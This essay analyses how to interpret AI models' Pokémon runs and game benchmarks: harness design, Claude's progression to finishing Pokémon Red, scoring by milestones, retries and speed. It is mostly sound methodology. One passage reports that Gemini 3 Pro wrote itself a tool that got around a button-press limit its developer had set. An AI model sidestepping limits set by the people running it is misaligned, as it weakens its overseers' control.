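Karten and colleagues designed the speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to give every system the same task. Each had to play Pokémon Emerald from the start until it beat Roxanne, the first gym leader.

The organizers divided this part of the game into 15 milestones. They ranked systems by the number of milestones reached, ranked those that reached all 15 by time, and broke ties by the number of actions. A reply containing one or more button presses counted as one action. Unlike on the streams, the game kept running while a system was thinking, so slow reasoning increased its time.

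The standard interface supplied the picture and some facts about the player's team, such as its levels and health. It did not reveal the state of puzzles, moving obstacles, items or the moves that the creatures knew. Teams could build whatever they liked around this. To describe the resulting systems, Karten and colleagues used five dimensions:

- **State:** what the system receives about the game, from a plain picture to a full readout of the memory.
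- **Tools:** what it can do, from pressing buttons to finding routes or running code.
- **Memory:** how it keeps information that no longer fits into the model's context window.
- **Feedback:** how it finds out that an action or plan has failed.
- **Fine-tuning:** whether anyone gave the model extra training for the game.

According to Karten and colleagues' table, none of the models on the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams had extra training for the game. Their account of feedback is less reliable. They write that the streams had no explicit mechanism for a system to evaluate its own decisions, and they present the critic in their own harness as a key difference. But *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* described critics in both the Claude and Gemini harnesses in April 2025, about three months before the competition opened.

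Leading models completed effectively 0% of the task without a harness, by which Karten and colleagues mean added modules for perception, memory or planning. The models still had some software, since no model can play a game without any. They wandered around, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations.

The organizers also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which AI companies built mainly for programming. These programs let the models work on long tasks, and the organizers connected them to tools for reading the game, pressing buttons and finding routes. The models still lost track of their progress and what they had left to do. Poor memory is a likely cause, since they had a route-finding tool but no memory beyond their context windows. But the organizers' own harness differed from these programs in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of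 any one difference.

In that harness, the same kinds of models could finish. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of five models, averaging about 2 hours and 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took from 6 hours and 25 minutes to 20 hours and 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 was faster than Claude but slower than the two Gemini models. Claude's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest on the same task in the same harness, so a ranking based on single runs could easily be wrong.

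When neither the model nor the harness can do the task alone, no percentage describes how much of the result comes from each. Adding the harness took models from about 0% to 100% in these results, but that doesn't give the harness all of the credit. The organizers' harness can't play without a model, so the same reasoning would give the model all of the credit too. It makes more sense to ask what changes when someone replaces one part and keeps the other.

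Six of the 22 teams with valid entries completed the task. This table lists four of them alongside the organizers' tests and the human times.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym | How it played |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes | Person |
| Heatz (1st) | 40:13 | Small networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | 1:14:43 | Networks trained by reinforcement learning |
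| Average human players | 1:22:05 | People |
| Anthonys (3rd) | 1:29:17 | Language model in a harness |
| Deepest (5th) | 2:04:29 | Gemini 2.5 Flash in a harness |
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 2:24:00 on average | Organizers' harness |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6:25:00 to 20:45:00 | Organizers' harness |

Heatz used neural networks, not a language model, to play the game in 40:13, about half the average human time. A language model had first divided the task into smaller goals and written a program for each one. When a program failed, the model read a summary of what had happened and revised the program. Junik Bae, who built the system, then trained the networks to imitate the programs and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. They found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary fights and moved through menus faster. The result is good evidence that a language model can help build a fast player,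 but much weaker evidence of how well the model would play by itself.

Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet finished about 20 minutes faster than Gemini 3 Flash did on average in the organizers' harness. This suggests that a harness can make up for an older model, though one competition result compared with an average is limited evidence. Deepest's harness gave the model little help with maps. It provided no map data from the game's memory, and its route-finding tool used only squares the agent had already seen. But Deepest's designers also wrote a guidebook covering where to go and which first creature would do well against Roxanne, and supplied pictures of buildings the agent needed to find. This could be more or less help than a full map, depending on which parts of the game are hard for the model.

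Deepest took 649 actions, fewer than any other system that finished. Heatz took 1,608 but finished first, in a third of Deepest's time. Even under the same rules, the ranking depends on whether systems are compared by time or by number of actions.

Karten and colleagues concluded that a specialized harness was "a prerequisite for any progress" on their task. Results from newer models cast doubt on that as a general claim about Pokémon. The three models that won the first badge in *SpeedrunBench* used OpenCode, another general coding harness. Kimi K3 used the same harness and got stuck near the start, around the point where the player receives the Pokédex. These results suggest that the need for a specialized harness depends on how capable the model is. They don't directly overturn the earlier finding, because *SpeedrunBench* uses a different game, Pokémon Blue, and counts game frames rather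 than real time.

### The Jev runs

In September 2026, two developers separately tried to get Jev to play Pokémon Red. Jev picks from a list of options, each with some facts attached, without using the screen. It also outputs a confidence level for its choice.

After Jev failed to leave Pallet Town by choosing buttons, Christian Mathiesen built software that reads the game's memory and lists the actions the player can take, according to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*. Jev only has to pick one of them. The software never writes to that memory, so it can't cheat by moving the player or changing the team.

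Andrew Boyd's run, which reached the Hall of Fame, was a different project. It took less than a week, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude Opus 5 studied the log to decide how to rewrite the options, and it also changed the facts that came with them. By the end, the software's changelog had 474 entries, nearly all pairing an error with its fix.

Jev made some basic errors, such as trying 53 times to walk through a closed entrance in the Elite Four's building and using the same staircase in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. Opus 5 cut the text it sent to Jev by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. The harness slowed from about one decision per second to one every six seconds to reduce repetitive behaviour. Boyd's system also used helpful suggestions from viewers in the chat to improve the options.

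Together, these runs come close to being an experiment, though nobody planned them as one. Jev failed when it had to choose buttons and succeeded when it chose from a list of meaningful actions, which is a much easier task. Someone who writes a list such as "heal the team", "enter the gym" and "train in the grass" has already worked out what is worth doing and how to do it, so the player only has to decide when. However, the successful run also had a different developer and far more outside help.

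Reaching the Hall of Fame is therefore weak evidence of what Jev can do alone. One test would be to replace Jev with a program that picks from Boyd's list at random. If that program also reached the Hall of Fame, most of the success would be due to the list and the repairs. If it kept losing fights that Jev won, Jev's choices mattered. The company Boyd founded sells a platform for building AI agents, so a success that depends on good software around the model is still a good advertisement for it, but readers can learn less from it about Jev.

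### Thin or thick?

People who favour thin harnesses worry that results from a thick one reflect the engineer's skill as well as the model's. Hershey said he had deliberately tried not to "hyper engineer" his. He thought it would be trivial to build a better program for beating Pokémon with Claude as one part of it. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* doubts that it would be trivial but shares the concern, and argues that Pokémon is a good benchmark only if models can mostly manage without specialized tools. The Jev finish is a good argument for this view, because so much of the work went into the list.

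The case for thick harnesses is that for long tasks, people usually run the model inside software that saves notes, runs code and checks results. Karten and colleagues say that ideas from the Pokémon harnesses, such as lasting memory and planning at several levels, have influenced coding agents like Claude Code. A test that leaves these features out may underestimate what the model can do for a user. Thin harnesses also bias the result, because a model that gets only screenshots and reads pixel art badly can fail before the test shows whether it can plan.

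A thin harness is better for finding out how well a model handles a task that nobody has prepared for it, which matters to someone who wants to give it unfamiliar work without hiring an engineer. A thick harness is better for finding out what a skilled developer can get the model to do, which is more useful to a company deciding whether to build a product. A thick harness is also better for testing a claim that a model can't do something.

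The thickness of a harness is still a crude measure, because some help would be available in almost any job and some exists only for Pokémon. A model working on a company's accounts could also have notes, summaries, a critic and the ability to run code, but not an overlay that colours every possible action red or blue, or a guidebook for each puzzle. Success with general aids is better evidence about a model's wider usefulness than success with a map and a list of moves, even if both harnesses contain the same amount of code. By that standard, we learn more about the models from the first badges in OpenCode than we learn about Jev from Boyd's finish, even though the badges cover only the start of the game.

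The distinction is harder to draw when a model writes the harness. In 2025, a reader of *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* suggested letting a model build its own software to work around its limitations. The essay's author doubted that the models of the time could do it, because they didn't seem to understand their own flaws. Opus 5 did something similar in Boyd's run, but it worked around Jev's flaws rather than its own. If Opus 5 had been playing the game itself, those workarounds would have counted as part of its performance.

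## What does doing better than an earlier model show?

Viewers in 2025 could not tell whether Gemini or Claude was the better Pokémon player, because the two models ran in harnesses built by different people. Comparing one Claude model with an earlier one avoids much of this problem. David Hershey of Anthropic has given Pokémon Red to successive Claude models since 2024, each time in a harness of his own, and one of them finished the game in May 2026. How much of the improvement came from the models depends on what else changed between attempts.

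### From the first house to the Hall of Fame

Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house where the game begins. Hershey took up the project around June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He told Engadget that he spent "some ungodly number of hours tinkering" before Claude could leave and find Professor Oak. He tried again that autumn with an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. He first thought "you could squint and see signs of life" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

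That model won three badges in Anthropic's own test, but the public stream went less well. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, one run picked up Flash, a move that lights dark caves, after about 118,000 actions. It was still stuck almost three weeks and nearly 100,000 actions later.

Hershey restarted the stream with Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, according to *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the information page of the rival stream. Over the following months, Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet had. But viewers noticed that the newer models were quicker to reach the places where they got stuck, which were the maze in the Rocket Hideout and the tree in front of the fourth gym.

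Opus 4.5 got past both in late 2025. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), written by an anonymous viewer and edited by Julian Bradshaw, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The model needed 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co. and just over 50,000 more to get through it. It then spent 112,000 steps in the Pokémon Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. It could not keep track of which switch did what, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes. It eventually found the key it needed, but the writer likened this to monkeys typing Shakespeare, which suggests that it succeeded largely by chance.

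At about 230,000 steps, Opus 4.5 was working on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two weeks after Opus 4.5 had entered the cave, and Hershey restarted the game with the new model. It reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 got through and finished the game in May 2026. It lost to the Champion in a close fight, then bought healing items and won on a later attempt.

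| Model | Furthest point in Pokémon Red | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | First house | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Third badge | About 215,000 by April 2025 in one streamed run |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No further than 3.7 Sonnet | |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | About 230,000 |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | About 30,000 to reach it |
| Opus 4.7 | Finished | Not comparable with earlier counts |

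### What such a series supports

The same developer, Hershey, ran these models on the same game, in a harness that stayed broadly similar and gave less help than Gemini's did in 2025. He also mostly left the models alone. If his engineering had been driving the results, they should also have improved between May and November 2025, but they stalled. The series is therefore much better evidence of Claude's improvement at Pokémon than any comparison between the Claude and Gemini streams could be.

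But the furthest point reached is a coarse measure. By that measure, four models in a row made no progress, and Opus 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.5, even though it reached the same cave in roughly an eighth of the steps.

Much of the eightfold difference comes from two buildings where Opus 4.5 got lost and spent about 162,000 of its 230,000 steps. But Opus 4.6 was better in other parts of the game too. Opus 4.5 used up to 68,000 steps outside those two buildings, more than twice what Opus 4.6 needed for the whole game.

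Charts of the series can also be misleading, because the middle of Pokémon Red has no fixed order and whoever draws a rising line has to choose an order for the milestones. One reader of *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* plotted the raw data and found that Opus 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to do other tasks and came back later. A smooth line hides these detours and the time the model wasted walking back and forth.

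### The harness changed too

Hershey's project keeps a list of changes to the harness, and Joshua Levine has quoted the entries for Opus 4.5. The tool that walks Claude to a chosen square had accidentally led it across spinning tiles, and the model had no way of noticing. Hershey marked those tiles as closed to the tool. He also made the harness wait for the character to stop spinning before taking the next picture.

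Both changes make the Rocket Hideout easier. It is one of the two places where earlier models had failed for months, and the harness caused some of their failure there. But neither change affects the tree in front of the fourth gym, which Opus 4.5 also got past, so the changes can't account for its whole advance.

For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots. He also let the model press more buttons in one step, including several presses of the A button in conversations and menus. Other changes over the series removed help. Earlier versions had a critic, hints for interpreting the pictures, and more general advice on how to play.

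The zoom tool seems to have been added because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had failed to use the switches in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 recognized the switches without zooming. The stored screenshots occasionally helped. In Cerulean City, the model mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop and walked past it. When it later saw the real shop, it worked out from its saved screenshot that the first building must have been the Center. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* does not treat this tool as decisive.

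The extra button presses may have mattered more than the zoom tool, as one reader thought. Wild creatures constantly interrupt a player in Victory Road, and running away means clicking through several messages. If the model can do that in one step, the fight takes up less of its context window, which leaves more room for the puzzle. But Bradshaw's side of the discussion lists the old limit on button presses among the aids that Hershey removed, because it was there to prevent mistakes, so removing it can hurt a careless model even if it helps a careful one.

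Several readers asked whether anyone had run the old models in the new harness. Nobody knew of such a run, and the readers were told that the game is too long and expensive for a rigorous test.

Changing the harness weakens a comparison less when the newer model gets less help than the older one had. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue again around March 2026, after Joel Zhang had removed its text map, its prepared helpers for routes and boulder puzzles, and its information about which squares were open. If a newer model does as well with less help, the help can't explain the result. But Gemini could still write programs to find its way, so it may have replaced some of what Zhang removed. The same reasoning would apply to Claude Fable 5's screenshot-only run, but that run was on FireRed, so it doesn't extend the series on Red.

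### Fewer steps, more button presses

The longer button sequences also make Opus 4.7's step count hard to compare with the other models'. Suppose a developer changes the harness so that a newer model can press more buttons per step than an older one could. The newer model could then cross the same cave in fewer steps without playing any better.

| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
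| Steps | 1,000 | 600 |
| Button presses per step | 2 | 5 |
| Total button presses | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The newer model needs 40% fewer steps but 50% more button presses. It may choose five moves in one step, hit a wall on the second and have to find its way back. If a developer reports only one of these counts, that choice determines whether the newer model appears better or worse than the earlier one.

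If the older model had made the same 2,000 presses at five per step, it would have taken 400 steps and beaten the newer model by both measures. But it might have done worse with five presses per step, because it planned badly more than two moves ahead. We would have to run it that way to find out.

One reader suspected that something like this happened with the real models, and that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. The reader added that the older models might simply have used longer sequences to make more mistakes. Both guesses affect any claim about how much faster Opus 4.7 was, but not the fact that it finished and the others did not.

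Karten and colleagues found a milder disagreement between two measures when they ran Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro in the same harness on the opening of Pokémon Emerald. Flash needed more actions than Pro but finished sooner, presumably because it answers faster. A person waiting for the result would choose Flash, but a researcher interested in how well each action was chosen would prefer Pro.

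### How much was luck?

Each Claude model has played the game through only once or a few times on the public stream, so a difference between two models could partly come from variation between runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took very different amounts of time to get out of Mt. Moon from one attempt to the next. On its third attempt, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, because the game then returns the player to a Pokémon Center. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone in 2025 because its bag happened to be full when it needed to pick something up. In the PokéAgent Challenge, one model's slowest run took over three times as long as its fastest.

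Opus 4.7 was lucky not to have Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave. Earlier Claudes had used it when they got confused, which reset the puzzles and lost them hours of work. By the time Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, it already had a full team, and none of its creatures could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag, so it could not have used Dig to leave Victory Road.

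Viewers disagree about how much this mattered. Some considered Dig one of Claude's worst problems. Another argued that it would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved each of them several times without much trouble. The second view seems more likely for this model, since its notes let it recover from a reset. Leaving the cave would have been a bigger setback for Opus 4.6, which once deleted its note on what a switch looked like.

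*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimated in 2025 that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and might take a year, by which time there would be new models. With so few runs available, the evidence is strongest for differences that are large compared with the variation between runs. The difference between 3.0 Sonnet and Opus 4.7 is certainly that large. Showing that Opus 4.1 played slightly better than Opus 4 would take far more runs than anyone has published.

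### How a small improvement can finish the game

To finish Pokémon Red, a player has to get past every compulsory obstacle. If a model gets past each one with a certain probability before its developer gives up, and the obstacles are independent, then its chance of finishing is the product of those probabilities:

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A large increase in how often a new model finishes a game may not reflect a broad improvement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model must get past ten obstacles to finish. If it has a 95% chance at each of nine obstacles and a 2% chance at the tenth, it will finish about 1.3% of the time. A successor that has a 90% chance at the tenth obstacle and is no better at the others will finish about 57% of the time. If the successor instead improves from 95% to 99% at each of the other nine, it will still finish less than 2% of the time.

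This is close to what happened in Victory Road. Opus 4.6 got through the first puzzle by trial and error, but each later one had more squares to try, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch. Opus 4.7 recognized the switches, so it had a target. One fairly specific weakness had kept Opus 4.6 from reaching the end of the game.

In other respects, Opus 4.7 was not clearly better than Opus 4.6. It often gave up on a dungeon as soon as it ran into difficulty, even when everything it needed was inside. After some trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to get Flash, which lights the tunnel for human players. The harness already marked the open squares for Claude, so the trip was useless. Viewers disagreed about whether the model had become more or less stubborn.

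*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* concludes that Opus 4.7 was smarter than its predecessors, but "not by something one could honestly call a big leap". Small improvements had accumulated until they were enough to finish the game. This conclusion comes from watching the stream rather than from a measurement, but the details above support it, and so do forecasts. One reader who followed predictions on the website Metaculus said that, since February, forecasters had mostly expected Claude to finish in May or June. A result that people predict three months ahead is unlikely to reflect a sudden jump in ability, although forecasters in 2025 had expected it to happen much sooner.

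A small gain in skill can still make a large difference in usefulness. If a system reliably fails at the last stage of a task, it is useless to someone who needs the finished work, but the next version may complete it. While Opus 4.6 was stuck, viewers could not tell whether it lacked one skill or many.

A model that gets past old obstacles can still be slowed by later ones. Opus 4.5 solved both of the problems that had stopped Claude in 2025, but Silph Co. and the Mansion then each took it longer than everything before Silph Co. put together.

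Opus 4.5 also had less time to get unstuck, with only about two weeks in Victory Road before Hershey restarted the game, while Opus 4.6 had months. Opus 4.5 had already escaped from Silph Co. after weeks of apparently hopeless searching, when it picked up the key on what looked like a whim. It might have got through Victory Road the same way if the run had continued, so its failure to finish doesn't show that it couldn't.

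### A large gain over a weak model

Developers like to report ratios, such as three times as many badges or a tenth of the steps. These measure only relative success. To compare the newer model with a person, one also has to know how the older model compared:

newer model's time / human's time = (older model's time / human's time) / improvement factor

A model that is ten times faster than an older one still takes ten times as long as a person if the older model took 100 times as long. If the older model took only twice as long as a person, the newer one finishes in a fifth of the person's time.

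Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about an eighth of its predecessor's steps, the largest measured gain between two neighbouring models in the Claude series, but it didn't finish the game. Opus 4.7 did finish, though no one has shown a comparable gain in speed for it. A reader who judged the models by their speed gains would wrongly pick Opus 4.6 as the first to finish.

The ratio is meaningless when the earlier model is weak enough. Claude 3.0 Sonnet won no badges, so a model that wins just one is infinitely better by this measure. 3.0 Sonnet's failure also didn't measure the model alone. The hours Hershey spent tinkering with the next generation show how much the software mattered, even in the game's first house.

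*SpeedrunBench* reports its results as percentages of a human record, which shows how the value of an improvement depends on the starting point. In the platform game SuperTux, the best runs took 118% of the record time, so a model that was 1.2 times as fast would break the record. That would be a greater achievement than Claude Opus 5's threefold lead over Grok 4.6 in Pokémon Blue, which still left it far behind the record.

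Completion alone, by contrast, can hide differences between models. Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol all won the badge, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have rated them equal. It would also have recorded every Claude model from 3.0 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 as failing the full game. A developer who reports completion, time and a human baseline lets readers see both kinds of progress.

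### The missing runs

Apart from luck, the main doubt about Opus 4.7's win is that the model and the harness changed together. Either model could be paired with either harness, and the public has seen two of the four combinations.

| | Harness used for Opus 4.6 | Harness used for Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.6** | Stuck in Victory Road | No known run |
| **Opus 4.7** | No known run | Finished |

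Let *p* stand for the share of runs that finish. The difference between the two known combinations is then the sum of two effects:

p(4.7, new) − p(4.6, old) = [p(4.7, new) − p(4.6, new)] + [p(4.6, new) − p(4.6, old)]

The first bracket is what the new model adds in the new harness, and the second is what the new harness adds for the old model. If Opus 4.6 also finished in the new harness, Hershey's changes would explain much of the improvement. If Opus 4.6 stayed stuck there and Opus 4.7 finished in the old harness, the improvement would be due to the model. Opus 4.7 may also need the new harness while Opus 4.6 can't benefit from it, in which case neither change would have been enough alone.

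Opus 4.7 saw the switches without the zoom tool in the one run observed, so it would probably have got through Victory Road in the old harness too, though more slowly.

The closest thing to such a test is a race that Zhang held between two Gemini models, described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both models played in his current harness, so the race covers one column of the table. According to a second-hand account, Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro finished in 17 days, by which time Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges. The account projects that the older model would have needed 69 days and over 15 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), against 1.88 billion tokens for the newer model.

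The size of the lead makes luck an unlikely explanation, even with one run each. The projections are much less reliable, because they require a guess about places the older model had not yet reached. For example, an accurate projection for Opus 4.5 as it entered Silph Co. would have had to include the 162,000 steps it then took in two buildings. The two projections also give different gains, fourfold in days and eightfold in tokens. The models had the same harness but used it differently. Gemini 3 Pro wrote itself a tool for entering long button sequences, which got around a limit that Zhang had set. Writing the tool is a sign of ability, but it means the models can't be compared fairly by steps.

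A full test of the two Claudes would need several runs of each combination. If the newer model finished all four of its runs and the older one finished none of its four, chance would be a poor explanation. If four finishes were spread at random over eight runs, all of them would fall to the newer model once in 70 cases. Less clear-cut results need more runs. For example, the newer model might finish eight runs out of ten and the older one three out of ten. If the models were equally good, the newer one would get at least eight of those eleven finishes about 3.5% of the time. Ten runs of each of the four combinations would mean 40 playthroughs, far more than anyone has attempted.

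A much cheaper test would cover only the disputed part of the game. An emulator can save the exact state of a game and load it again, so a developer could start both models at the entrance to Victory Road with the same team, items and notes. Half of the runs could include a creature that knows Dig, which would settle that argument too. The developer would have to set the same time limit for every run and count steps, button presses and game time. The test would not show which model is better at the rest of Pokémon Red, but Opus 4.6 had already reached that cave.

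## What does finishing part of a game show, and what does finishing all of it add?

Claude Opus 4.6 won all eight badges in Pokémon Red but never finished the game. It spent months in Victory Road, an area that only players with all eight badges can enter. It would get full marks if scored by badges but zero if scored by completed games, the same score as Claude 3.0 Sonnet, which never left the first house.

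Most scoring systems fall between these extremes. A researcher counts how many milestones the model reaches and often turns the count into a percentage. The score can distinguish between two models that both fail to finish, but readers can easily mistake the percentage for the share of the game the model can play.

### Unequal steps on the scale

One level on such a scale can be far harder to reach than another. Opus 4.5 spent nearly four times as many steps in the Pokémon Mansion as on everything before Silph Co., but clearing the Mansion gives access to only one more badge.

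The number of milestones is also somewhat arbitrary. For the stretch from the start of Pokémon Red or Blue to the first badge, one benchmark uses 12 milestones and another uses 13. Suppose a model passes 10 of 12 and scores 83.3%. If the researchers add three easy milestones near the start, the same run passes 13 of 15 and scores 86.7%.

The position of a hard obstacle matters even more. In a game with 20 obstacles in a fixed order, a model that can pass all but one scores 95% if that one comes last and 0% if it comes first. When Kimi K3 got stuck around the Pokédex in *SpeedrunBench*, for example, its low score didn't measure how well it would have played the rest of the opening.

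Reporting the furthest point a model reached and the number of steps it took is more informative than weighting each milestone by the time people need to reach it. Such weights would help somewhat, but they would still be wrong for models, which often get stuck in places that people find easy.

### How much of the game a score covers

A benchmark may also cover much less of a game than its name suggests. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 12 popular video games, including Pokémon Red. The Pokémon task ends when the player defeats Brock, the first gym leader, and the score depends on how many of 12 story events the player has triggered. A model that triggers ten of them has completed 83.3% of the list, possibly without winning a badge.

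Pleines and colleagues estimate that the end of Cerulean City is 20% of the way through Pokémon Red. Brock comes well before that, so even a perfect score on *Orak*'s Pokémon Red task covers less than a fifth of the game.

Several of the other tasks are similarly short. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the model has to solve only the first stage, and it gets partial credit if it fails. In Stardew Valley, a farming game, it plays 13 days. In Super Mario, the character runs to the right automatically and the model decides only how high to jump, so a good score doesn't show whether it can find its way around a level.

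Park and colleagues had good practical reasons to use short tasks. They tested 15 models, and a single full playthrough of Pokémon Red can take a model months. They also state clearly where each task ends. But a number copied from a column headed "Pokémon Red" can mislead readers without the description of the task.

The opening of Pokémon also tests fewer skills than the whole game. For example, it has none of the boulder puzzles that stopped Opus 4.6. A model that does well in the opening may still fail later because of weaknesses that the opening doesn't test.

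### What retries do to a completion rate

Full completion avoids the problem of choosing milestones, but it depends heavily on how many chances the player gets. Suppose that a game has 20 obstacles, the player passes each one with probability 0.95, and a single failure ends the game. The chance of finishing is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

This player is good at every part of the game but fails to finish it almost two times out of three. If *p* is the chance of passing each obstacle, the player passes an average of *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁰ obstacles before the game ends. The average partial score is that sum divided by 20.

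| Chance of passing each obstacle | Average partial score | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1% |
| 90% | 40% | 12% |
| 95% | 61% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Partial scores are more useful than completion rates for comparing weak players. The 80% player would probably finish none of ten runs, and a much worse player could easily do the same, but their average progress would differ. Between 90% and 95%, however, the completion rate triples while the partial score rises by only about half, so a developer who reports only completions can make the improvement look much larger.

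Now suppose that the player can retry. The chance of passing an obstacle within *m* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With two attempts at each obstacle, the 95% player finishes about 95% of the time, and with three, over 99% of the time. With unlimited retries, the player is practically certain to finish and needs only about 21 attempts in total, because each obstacle takes 1/*p* attempts on average.

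With unlimited retries, a player can also get past an obstacle it is very bad at. If the player passes one of the 20 obstacles only 1% of the time, that obstacle takes 100 attempts on average, while the other 19 still take about 20 altogether. The player eventually finishes, but it spends about five-sixths of its attempts on that one obstacle.

Whether the player reaches that finish depends on how many attempts the developer allows. With 100 attempts at the hard obstacle, the player gets past it in 63% of runs, and with 300, in about 95%. The player's skill is the same in both cases, so the completion rate partly measures the number of attempts allowed.

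AI systems that finish a game can take very different amounts of time to do it. According to the forum post *hurtling through 2026*, Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 112,000 steps over several months to finish Pokémon Red, while Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed in about 50 hours. Both models get a tick in a table of completed games. Because the games and harnesses differed, we can't use the times to measure how much better Fable 5 plays, but leaving them out would hide most of the difference between the two results.

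The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, more attempts help only if the player eventually tries something different. People usually learn from a failure, so their chances improve. A model's chances may get worse if it writes a wrong conclusion in its notes and follows it every time. Opus 4.5's long walk around the fourth gym was close to this.

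### Can a player fail upwards?

Soon after Claude won its first badges, a forum commenter argued that Pokémon lets a player "fail upwards". The player can't lose a badge, each obstacle is a fairly self-contained fight or navigation problem, and the game has no dead ends. So a player with a reasonable chance at each obstacle will eventually finish, even with many mistakes. On this view, the game already divides the goal into steps, so finishing it shows that a model can solve a series of separate problems, but not that it can plan those steps by itself.

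Much of what happened on the streams fits this description. A player that loses a fight wakes up at a Pokémon Center with less money but keeps its badges and its creatures' experience. In a game that penalized wandering, Opus 4.5's run would have ended long before it picked up the key in Silph Co.

However, the Claude models that stalled in 2025 had the same protection against losing progress as Opus 4.7, and so did Opus 4.6 during its months in Victory Road. The game's forgiving design therefore can't explain why Opus 4.7 succeeded and the others did not.

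A defender of the argument could reply that it applies only to players with a reasonable chance at every obstacle, and that the stuck models had no such chance at one of them. That is a fair reply, but it implies that finishing the game shows that no compulsory obstacle was out of the model's reach, given its harness and the time it had. Getting through 95% of the game doesn't show this.

Players can also lose more progress than the argument suggests. The boulders in Victory Road go back to their starting positions when the player leaves the cave, and a model can delete a note that it needs. The biggest exception is the end of the game, where the player has to win five fights in a row. Suppose that a player has an even chance in each. If it kept every win, it would need 10 fights on average. Because any loss sends it back to the first of the five, it needs 62:

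(1/0.5⁵ − 1) / (1 − 0.5) = 62

In practice, players can improve their chances by training and buying healing items between attempts. Even so, the last part of Pokémon requires more consistency than the rest.

The point about planning applies more to the opening of the game than to the middle, where the player must choose what to do next and may need an item from a distant town. But the player can recover from most bad choices there, so finishing Pokémon is weak evidence that a model can handle a task in which an early mistake is permanent.

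### Speed after completion

Once several models can finish a task, completion alone no longer distinguishes them. This seemed a distant problem in 2025, when a benchmark called VideoGameBench tested whether models could complete popular video games. *SpeedrunBench* cites it as evidence that doing so is still challenging for leading models. That evidence is out of date for Pokémon, since several models have now finished a full game. Most of those runs used harnesses that people had prepared for Pokémon, so they don't show how current models would do on VideoGameBench, though current models could do better than its 2025 result.

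Researchers at Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, built SpeedrunBench with colleagues at two universities and released it in October 2026. The benchmark scores models by how fast they reach a goal, because there is almost always a faster route. It includes nine games, and for three genres it pairs famous games with an obscure open-source one, which is much less likely to be covered in the models' training data.

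| Genre | Famous games | Open-source counterpart | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform game | Super Mario Brothers, Super Mario Land | SuperTux | Finish one level |
| Role-playing game | Pokémon Blue/Red | Tuxemon | Beat the first gym |
| Racing game | Mario Kart 64 | SuperTuxKart | Fast time on one track |

The other two games are Civilization I, a strategy game, and Astray, a maze puzzle. As in *Orak*, the tasks cover only part of the games they are named after. *SpeedrunBench* reports that models approach world records in simple platform games, but that result covers only one level.

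The models play in three settings. In the online setting, a model sees the current screen and chooses the next button press or a short sequence of presses. In the two offline settings, it repeatedly edits a full list of presses, starting from nothing in one and from a slow but working route in the other. The offline settings don't require the model to see the screen, so researchers can also test text-only models.

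In the online test on Pokémon Blue, three models won the first badge. The table converts their frame counts into minutes at the Game Boy's rate of about 60 frames per second.

| Player | Frames | Minutes of game time | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 | 11.8 |

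A completion score would rank these three equal, but their order by speed is less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure comes from one run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's times in the PokéAgent Challenge varied more than threefold. The human record is also a harsh standard for an online run, because record holders practise a route many times and publish only their best attempt.

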